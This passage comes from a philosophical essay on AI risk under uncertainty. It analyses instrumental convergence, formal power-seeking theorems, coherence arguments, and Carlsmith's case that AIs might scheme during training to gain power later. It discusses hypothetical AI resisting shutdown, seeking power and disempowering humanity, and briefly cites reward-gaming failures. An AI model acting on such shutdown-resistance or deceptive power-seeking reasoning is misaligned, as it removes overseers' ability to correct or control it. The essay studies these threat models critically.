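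titotal also warns against treating ignorance as evidence for a moderate probability. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might think it arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next fifty years, and so answer 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. The modest-sounding answer is several hundred times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

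Leaving AI unrestricted is also a choice. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 trillion. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of that loss is more than 1 in 1,000. Refusing to estimate the chance doesn't show that it is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good political principle, but our ignorance of AI doesn't imply it, so a person has to accept it on political grounds.

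### Imprecise probabilities and complete ignorance

Some philosophers and statisticians would rather give a range of probabilities than a single number. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, a set of probability assignments represents one person's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise view. The range runs from the lowest probability any member assigns to the highest.

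In a standard example, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3. The principle of indifference also gives blue a probability of 1/3, but the true proportion of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and giving blue that whole range as its probability preserves this information. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. An imprecise probability can explain both choices as a preference for known odds.

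Complete ignorance would then be a range from 0 to 1. Such a range may never narrow. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and Vallinder examines it in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. On a committee that included every possible opinion about the yearly chance of AGI, some members would have begun so sure that AGI is easy that even after 70 years without it they would expect it next year. Others would always have been sure that it is nearly impossible, so the committee's range would be as wide as it was in 1956.

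*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids this problem. For example, a committee could learn from failures if its members all used Davidson's yearly model with first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100. By 2021 its range for AGI by 2036 would have been 1.5% to 8.9%. But the limits of 1/1000 and 1/100 came from other technologies, so a person who rejects precedents needs another reason to exclude members with more extreme first-trial probabilities.

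Norton concludes that in complete ignorance, every claim that could be either true or false gets the same degree of belief, and that neither a probability nor a set of probabilities can represent this state. Norton imagines someone waiting for a coded message who thinks a certain code number means "sea" and then learns that it means "not sea". If they know nothing about the subject, their confidence in the claim the number stands for shouldn't change, so a claim and its negation get the same degree of belief.

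Since each claim gets the same degree of belief as its negation, "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2100" must get the same degree too. The 2030 claim implies the 2100 claim, so it can't deserve more belief. Similarly, "no AGI by 2100" implies "no AGI by 2030", so it can't deserve more belief than "no AGI by 2030". Each of these negations gets the same degree as the original claim, so "AGI by 2100" can't deserve more belief than "AGI by 2030", and the two degrees must be equal. Probabilities can't work like this in general, because the probability of "AGI by 2100" is the sum of the probabilities that AGI first arrives in each period before then.

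By this standard, anyone who is more confident of AGI by 2100 than by 2030 is not completely ignorant. But on Norton's account, a state of complete ignorance is of little practical use. Nobody can use it to decide which bet to take, and Norton acknowledges that the usual rule for learning from evidence doesn't work on it.

### Belief and Plausibility

Most people have some evidence about AI but are ignorant of much else about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to report both the evidence and the ignorance. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The brief uses a theory of evidence with two measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

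In Lohn's example, we have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Our Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because we know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have stars. If someone insists on a probability, Lohn suggests 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

That 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. If we instead applied the principle of indifference and gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star, the answer would be 5/12. The Belief and the Plausibility are the same under either assumption.

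Lohn writes an opinion about AI as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance. The probability of a catastrophe is then *C*/(*C* + *N*). One group of forecasters worried about AI gave a 25% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, and very different sets of the three numbers give that same probability.

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
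|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

A person with the upper triplet thinks they know the odds, as a gambler knows the odds of drawing a heart from a full pack. A person with the lower one has almost no evidence and could change their mind completely after learning a little more. Someone with no evidence at all has the triplet [0, 0, 1], so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no probability.

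Norton had objected that zero Belief is ambiguous in this theory, since it can mean either ignorance or firm disbelief. Writing out all three numbers removes the ambiguity, but it doesn't settle where the numbers should come from. Lohn's account of the forecasters suggests that many came from precedents. The worried group was swayed by cases of a more intelligent species driving others extinct, while a skeptical group thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Rejecting both kinds of precedent would lower *C* for the worried group and *N* for the skeptics, and in both cases the amount removed would become ignorance.

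Combining opinions also requires choosing how to treat conflict between them. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of the opposite, and another, with independent evidence, is 20% and 80% certain. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe and 0.29 for conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.32. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives about 0.04. Lohn admits that no rule is always best and that some produce paradoxical results.

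Lohn also suggests that a high Plausibility might motivate stronger policy. But in the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility of *no* catastrophe is 0.999, slightly higher than that of catastrophe. With this much ignorance, almost every claim about AI is plausible, including the claim that a proposed policy would backfire.

### Choosing a policy without a probability

We can criticize some forecasts even if we know nothing about advanced AI. A forecaster who gives AGI a higher chance by 2030 than by 2100, or thinks extinction caused by AI is more likely than extinction from all causes together, has made a mistake whatever the facts are. Anyone who claims to be certain of disaster or of safety also needs evidence. But two forecasters who give the same event a 1% and a 30% chance may both be consistent, and ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either.

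A government can sometimes act without settling that dispute. If one policy does better than another whether AI is dangerous or not, the probability of danger doesn't affect the choice between them. If no policy is better in every case, a rule such as maximin, which picks the policy with the least bad worst outcome, can still rank them. Both methods require knowing what the cases are and what each policy would do in them. For instance, a government that expects an off switch to help even against a hostile AI is assuming the AI could not disable the switch, and needs evidence for that.

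## What follows for an agent whose goals are unknown

People who know nothing about an AI's goals may still be able to predict some of its behavior if they know it is good at achieving them. Suppose someone is about to switch off such a machine. Whether its goal is to make paperclips or to calculate the digits of π, it would get less done while off, so it has a reason to stop them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect and improve themselves, acquire resources, and keep anyone from modifying their goals. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

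Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the best-known account of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones. He began with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting grains of sand. If so, an AI's intelligence is no reason to expect it to have human motives. But instrumental convergence might still make part of its behavior predictable. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a future self with a different goal would work toward something else.

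Bostrom allowed for exceptions. A software agent that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy, and an agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. He also thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do it.

This reasoning uses no past cases, so it could partly replace the examples of other species in the argument about displacement.

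### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Bostrom's thesis combines a claim about what would help an agent with a claim about what the agent would do. A billion dollars would help many people reach their goals, but most never try to make it, because, as Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, the attempt takes time and may fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim. Thorstad hopes to receive a salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. That gives three claims about power:

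1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Agents with many different goals would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The second claim depends on what the agent would have to give up to gain power and how likely it is to succeed. The third also depends on how much the agent cares about what it would destroy.

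A person who rejects precedents can accept these examples, even though they are about people, because they serve as counterexamples. A single possible agent that finds power useful but doesn't pursue it is enough to show that finding power useful doesn't imply pursuing it. That agent doesn't need to resemble an AI, and an invented machine would work equally well.

One reply is that acquiring power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is making an assumption about its desires. This is only partly convincing, because the chance of failure is also a drawback, and a more capable agent would presumably fail less often whatever it wanted.

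The first claim is also vague. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the claim needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. The formal versions of the thesis avoid some of this vagueness by defining "useful", "likely" and "power" mathematically.

### Tarsney's random agent

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. The tree contains the choices the agent may face, chance events with their probabilities, and the final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice, and so gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this assignment a lottery. At any position, the agent has a set of lotteries it can still bring about. An expected-utility maximizer moves to the position whose set contains the lottery it values most.

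Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by picking its utility function, which gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, at random. The random process must treat outcomes symmetrically, so that swapping the values of two outcomes never makes an assignment more or less probable. It must also leave out no range of possible values, and it must almost never produce an agent that values all outcomes equally, because such an agent would have no real goals.

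In this framework, power means having a wider range of lotteries to choose from. Suppose one door leads to outcome A and another to a choice between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the second door. An agent that prefers A can get it through either door, and Tarsney assumes it picks one at random. If we ignore exact ties in value, half of all random agents prefer B, so three in four take the second door.

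Sometimes we can be certain what an agent will choose without knowing its goals. Suppose one door leads to A, B or C with equal probability, and a second door lets the agent pick whichever of the three it likes. Every agent will take the second door unless it values all three equally.

The options in most real choices are harder to compare because each rules something out. If one door leads to A and the other to a choice between B and C, neither door offers everything the other does. But if we swap the labels A and B for the first door only, it leads to B, which is one of the two outcomes the second door offers. Tarsney uses this kind of relabeling to define two further senses of power.

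| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it |
| A set that extends beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, and more, after relabeling | At least as likely to choose it |
| A set that extends beyond the other's in every direction, after relabeling | More likely to choose it |

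The result in the third row is weak because some extra options are useless. For example, one door might give A a chance of 1/2, B a chance of 1/3 and C a chance of 1/6. A second door lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One gives A 1/3 and B 1/2, the other gives A 1/6 and B 2/3, and both leave C at 1/6. The second door offers more options after relabeling, but compared with the first door, both lotteries only move probability from A to B. An agent therefore chooses the second door if it prefers B to A, which happens half the time.

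Many positions can't be ranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, could predict which ones random agents tend to choose. With four outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. The first position is better for an agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless, with an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. The second is better for an agent that finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless, with an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. We can't infer from symmetry which kind of agent is more common, so we would need to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice.

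This matters less if the agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would prefer another position to that one, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. How much the agent would risk to get it still depends on the alternative. Suppose success would give the agent its best outcome, worth 1, and failure its worst, worth 0. If leaving people in charge is worth 0.9 to the agent, it will try to take control only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if leaving them in charge is worth 0.1, any chance above 10% is enough.

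Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. We can't determine from the theorems which world an AI would be in.

Power in this sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would defer to any topping another suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power does limit another's, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean taking it from others, and the third claim depends on the answer.

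### Turner and colleagues on keeping options open

An earlier set of theorems comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems with rewards. In the model used by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward for each state it visits. A discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much it values later rewards, so that a reward one step away counts *γ* times as much as a reward now. The power of a state *s* is

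Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could get from *s* onward. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front turns a total into an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An "off" state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

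These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If the agent could only have a reward function that favors being off, then "off" would be the most powerful state. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many of these permutations favor each action. An action is better for "most" reward functions if at least as many permutations favor it as favor the alternative, whichever reward function they start with.

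For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off or in one of three other final states, and each of the four states has a different reward from 1 to 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Being off has the highest reward in six of them, or one in four.

The theorem on keeping options open generalizes this. Suppose that what the agent can do after one action contains a relabeled copy of what it can do after another, and that it can reach the states involved only through those two actions. Then at least as many permutations make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. To prove this, take any reward function that makes the second action strictly better and swap the rewards of matching states. The first action is then strictly better. Each swap gives a different reward function, so the second action can't be optimal for more permutations than the first.

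A further theorem covers agents that maximize their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent will not end up in a given final state if it can reach at least two others. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where an immediate death leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

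A more powerful position is not always the more popular choice. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) imagined a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Because the student can also go to college after trade school, trade school keeps all three careers open and so gives more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, two students in three should go straight to college, since trade school would only delay them.

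Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems apply to agents that always act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. The idea that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

### Dreamland and other objections

In the example with four final states, the 1 in 4 chance that "off" is best depends on counting "off" as a single state. Suppose that engineers replace it with six harmless states. In each, the machine is permanently cut off from the world and counts a different kind of animal. There are now nine final states, and the chance that a harmless one is best is 6 in 9. The machine now seems likely to accept confinement, although the engineers have changed only the states available to it and not its goals. The principle of indifference has the same weakness, because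 the probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are divided.

Thorstad turns this into a dilemma for the theorems by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything outside, so most reward functions favor going there. If we accept this conclusion, we can prevent the danger by building a Dreamland. If we reject it because a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, our objection depends on what the agent values rather than on the number of states, and we would have to consider what it values about the states outside too.

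A defender could reply that a machine outside Dreamland can count sheep too. Staying out would then offer all nine final states and entering only six of them, so no goal would make entering better. This reply uses Tarsney's simplest sense of power and doesn't depend on how many states each option offers. But it assumes that counting sheep outside is the same outcome as counting sheep in Dreamland. If the agent cares where it counts, or how soon it can start, each option offers something the other lacks.

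Thorstad also objects that a machine acts on the goals it has, not on permutations of them. If shutting down best serves its actual goal, it will shut down, even if most permutations of its rewards favor staying on. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) suggests that permutations could still matter if training might easily have given the machine a permuted goal, but the theorems don't support that claim about training. Thorstad compares the machine to a person deciding whether to help an old lady cross the street. The person could also rob, blackmail or murder her, and most permutations of their values would favor one of these crimes. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one.

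This objection limits the theorems but doesn't make them irrelevant. Suppose training gives 90% of machines the intended goal, which leads them to accept shutdown, and gives the other 10% random goals over the four final states. Three-quarters of that 10%, or 7.5% of all machines, would rather stay on. The three-quarters follows from the theorem, but we would need evidence about training to establish the 10% or to show that the failures are random. Similarly, Turner and colleagues would expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power, but they note that designers usually try to specify a good one, which may be hard.

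Thorstad also argues that the theorems involve premise shifting, which means proving one claim when the argument requires another. The theorems show that many agents would keep their options open or avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe requires that these agents would go as far as disempowering humanity. Avoiding shutdown would matter later in that argument, as a reply to the objection that people could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent might seek it to save whales or benefit humanity.

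An even earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to the third claim. It divides the universe into regions and gives an agent resources that it can move between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever it can gain something elsewhere by doing so. If it does care, it will still strip the region when the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad replies that the model takes as given how much the agent cares about each region. If the agent's designers made it care most about the region where people live, the same reasoning implies that it would send resources there.

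### Gallow's three biases

Gallow tests Bostrom's list of useful means by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Sia is biased toward one of *n* options if her chance of choosing it is better than 1/*n*. Gallow finds that she is biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and choosing options that give her more choices later, but finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

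Having more choices later can overlap with survival or power, but it isn't the same thing. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might even reduce her options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

Gallow also warns that a careless definition can make the value of power trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but have consequences, since an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some small risk to reach it. With some idealization, the results also cover survival. If an agent that survives could do nothing at all, and so get the same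 lottery as if it had been destroyed, then survival offers everything that destruction does.

Tarsney and Gallow can both be right, because they consider different decisions. Tarsney's result applies when surviving leaves every other option open. In Gallow's milk delivery example, gaining options takes time, and the agent wants to avoid the delay. To know which is the better guide to an AI's decisions, we would need to know what the AI would have to give up to survive or gain resources.

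Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a rational agent does not need to preserve its goals, since changing a goal is not a failure to pursue it. Tarsney avoids the issue by assuming that agents are certain their utilities will never change.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to doubts about the third claim. They give the example of a state that seeks power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it places some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Someone who rejects precedents can't use states to predict what an AI would do, but the general point doesn't depend on that example. If an agent values people's welfare at all, some gains in power are too small to be worth destroying those people.

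### What the theorems assume

The theorems don't depend on historical precedents, since their proofs don't use facts about apes, empires or earlier machines. Applying them to an AI, however, requires assuming that we have described its options correctly and that it maximizes expected utility, which is an empirical question. Most of the results also require symmetry between outcomes.

Symmetry needs no evidence if it only describes our ignorance. But our ignorance doesn't make an AI's goals random, just as not knowing a stranger's job doesn't make them equally likely to be a nurse or an astronaut. To treat symmetry as a fact about AI, we would need evidence that training produces goals in a roughly symmetric way. Under middle rejection, the behavior of earlier systems can't provide that evidence, but a theory of how training works might.

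Even without symmetry, if one position offers every outcome that another does, an expected-utility maximizer can do at least as well there, whatever its goals are. But whether a position meets that condition depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes. If being off now and being off in an hour count as the same outcome, a machine that can switch itself off later loses nothing by staying on. If they count as different, staying on rules out being off now, so a machine whose goal is to be off as soon as possible will switch itself off immediately.

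## Whether advanced AI would be an agent of that kind

The theorems about power apply to agents that maximize expected utility, and their conclusions are worrying only if the agents' goals differ from the ones people intended. The definition of advanced AI does not guarantee either condition, so someone who expects trouble from advanced AI has to show that it would pursue goals consistently and that some of those goals would be unintended.

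### Money pumps

The most abstract argument for consistency starts with an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Suppose a machine prefers running in Oslo to running in Dublin, Dublin to Madrid, and Madrid to Oslo, and will pay a dollar for each move to a place it prefers. It starts in Madrid, pays to move to Dublin, then to Oslo, then back to Madrid, and ends up where it started with three dollars less. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument is that an advanced AI would not let this happen to it, and that only an expected-utility maximizer is safe from every such trap.

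Writers on AI often credit the last step to "coherence theorems". Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems they had cited and found that none of them establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
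- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The theorem is not about losing money. Dutch book arguments do show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they put no limits on what the agent prefers. The complete class theorem rules out losing strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

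Completeness is the condition Thornley doubts most. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

In a money pump for gaps, the person starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers the album in exchange for both, and they accept, since they don't prefer what they have. Then someone offers the egg alone for the album, and they accept again, which leaves them with the egg but not the dollar. But their preferences didn't require the second trade. They could have kept the album by following the rule of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Thornley argues that an agent with transitive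 strict preferences who can foresee the trades can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences. Such an agent would be immune to every money pump for completeness and still not be an expected-utility maximizer.

This matters for the arguments about survival because a machine could have a preferential gap between being shut down today and being shut down tomorrow. Such a machine would have no preference that gave it a reason to resist shutdown today.

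A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses a looser version, in which an agent that avoids some particular kind of self-defeating behavior has some corresponding kind of coherence. The objection is fair, but the theorems about power assume an agent with complete preferences over lotteries, and the looser version doesn't establish that an agent would have them.

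Nobody has found a money pump for continuity either, meaning a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates it. An AI would violate continuity if, for example, it would pay a cent to avoid any chance of a nuclear war, however small.

Advanced AI would plausibly avoid money pumps, but we can infer only limited consistency in its preferences from this. Being immune to money pumps is useful only if someone is likely to try one, and a swindler may find it easier to lie. Making all of an AI's preferences consistent also takes computing power that developers could use to make it better at its work. We might therefore expect some pressure toward consistency, mostly where an AI would otherwise keep losing things it values.

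Even if we knew that an AI was perfectly consistent, we could predict very little about its behavior. The machine that went around in a circle may prefer Dublin on Mondays, Oslo on Tuesdays and Madrid on Wednesdays, in which case its trip maximized expected utility. If we can choose any utility function, we can describe any behavior as maximizing expected utility, including that of a machine that lets people switch it off. So although the argument uses no past cases, we can't conclude from it that an AI would seek power without knowing what kinds of outcomes the AI values.

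### What training selects for

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue more directly that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it want things. In their online resources for chapter 3 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers toward that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They don't mean that the AI would have feelings.

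*The Road to Wanting*, another of the book's online supplements, explains why this should happen, mostly with examples from animals. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution kept producing more flexible animals because general strategies work against a wider range of obstacles.

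They also give an example that doesn't depend on evolution. One driver memorizes the turns for each trip, and another learns a street map and plans routes. A town with 100 destinations has 9,900 possible trips from one to another, so the first driver needs a separate list of turns for each. The second needs only one map and a way to search it, and can also find another route if a road closes.

Part of this argument therefore passes the removal test. Even without the examples of wasps, beavers and human beings, planning handles more situations than a memorized list of the same size. If training rewards success on many varied problems and the system can't store an answer to each, planning has an advantage. This doesn't settle whether training would produce planning, but the reason for expecting it doesn't depend on a resemblance to animals.

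Planning alone doesn't give an AI the kind of wanting that would make it dangerous. A navigation program finds a new route when a road closes, but it doesn't try to stop the council from closing the road. A commenter on an earlier essay by Soares, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argued that we can build systems that achieve long-run goals without any core component wanting a long-run goal, as seems common in corporations. The commenter added that the danger depends greatly on how far ahead the wants extend.

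Yudkowsky expects the planning to spread beyond the tasks that produced it. In a dialogue with him, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that human goal-seeking carries over from the environment it evolved for to a new one only because people can reflect on it or because the environments are similar. Yudkowsky replied that it carries over because its underlying structure is simple, and simple patterns generalize widely. As evidence he cited the Apollo program, in which a species that had evolved to survive on Earth went to the Moon. Without that example, we would need another reason to think that consistent goal pursuit is simple for a machine to learn and that training would favor it over a collection of narrower habits.

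The claim that the goals would be the wrong ones relies more heavily on the example of evolution. In the same essay, Soares argues that an AI trained to achieve something may not want that thing. His example is that humans evolved to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to lead to having many descendants, but humans later invented birth control. Soares also told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book uses an analogy to human evolution on this point.

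Critics dispute whether natural selection is the right analogy for training an AI. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes that training is more like breeding animals, which seems more hopeful because breeders often get the temperament they select for. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, stress that AIs learn from human text and artificial problems rather than from living in tribes and finding mates. They use these differences to argue that AIs would not acquire human love and friendship, but the same differences make it harder to infer from human evolution how far an AI's goals would depart from its training.

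Even if we reject both evolution and breeding as analogies, different goals can still produce the same behavior. An AI that always gives answers its trainers approve of might aim to be helpful or to get approval, and training can't distinguish these goals if they always lead to the same answers. So wrong goals are possible, but we can't tell from this how likely they are.

### Counting the goals

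Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers whether an AI might behave well in training only because doing so would help it gain power later. One argument that this is likely, and not just possible, is based on counting goals. Very many goals could motivate such an AI, since good behavior would be a useful means to almost any of them. Its trainers intended far fewer. If the AI could come out of training with any of these goals, it probably won't have the intended one.

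Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument that doesn't treat the goals as equally likely. In his version, the many ways for training to produce a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless something else counts against it. Training could count against it by favoring the intended goal. Suppose that one intended goal and 999 others would all do equally well in training. If all were equally likely, the intended goal would have a probability of 0.1%. But if training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular alternative, its probability is 10,000/10,999, or about 91%. Training might favor the intended goal because a schemer has to spend effort working out how to behave, while an AI that simply has the intended goal does not. But a schemer's goal could be simpler and so perhaps easier for training to find. Carlsmith put the overall chance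 of scheming at about 25%, given ordinary training methods and an AI that pursues goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the whole method in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, pointing out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has been trained to sort pictures into cats and dogs, and we show it 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, about 10³⁰, and only one is entirely right. By counting, we should expect the network to do no better than a coin flip, but trained networks regularly do much better. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which here means treating every labelling as equally likely.

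Their example is about earlier AI systems, but as a counterexample it doesn't depend on advanced AI resembling them.

A defender can reply that the count should instead cover the possible settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's output. Far more of these settings may produce a simple, general rule than any particular odd labeling, which would explain why networks learn. But then the argument about goals needs a count of the weight settings that produce each goal, along with some idea of which settings training reaches. Nobody has that count, so Carlsmith's looser version seems about as much as the argument can support.

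### How wrong the goals would have to be

Thorstad objects that showing an AI's goals to be wrong isn't enough to show that it would cause a catastrophe, because the goals could be only slightly wrong. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't want to disempower anyone. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that a feasible amount of it outweighed the harm.

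Training has gone wrong in real AI systems. One system, rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks these failures depend on the systems being simple. Russell had imagined a superintelligent AI that gives everyone tumors to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, a language model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and then proposed this plan. It refused on the grounds that its goal was to reduce suffering.

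The refusal is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the means. As Thorstad acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to hide it. Thorstad also expects mistakes in generalizing to become rarer as systems meet more varied situations, "much as it does in humans". If resemblance to humans were the only support for this optimistic expectation, it would rest on a hidden analogy.

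### Building agents on purpose

Developers are trying to build agents, which makes goal pursuit more likely than if it could arise only by accident. RobertM observes in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are putting great effort into systems that can reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. This is a fact about present companies, which even middle rejection allows.

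An agent can be useful without being a utility maximizer. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that exact maximization would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real system falls short of it, and some could fall far short and still be useful. Grace imagines a household robot controlled by a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to make houses tidier, and it would have no tendency to make itself more consistent.

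A goal-directed system lets customers name an objective and leave the planning to it. But if a system that maximizes too hard does damage whenever its objective is slightly off, customers have a reason to buy one that maximizes less. Grace expects the market to settle on a level of goal pursuit that gets most of the work done without too many side effects for the user. That level might still be too high for everyone else, since the user doesn't bear all the harm.

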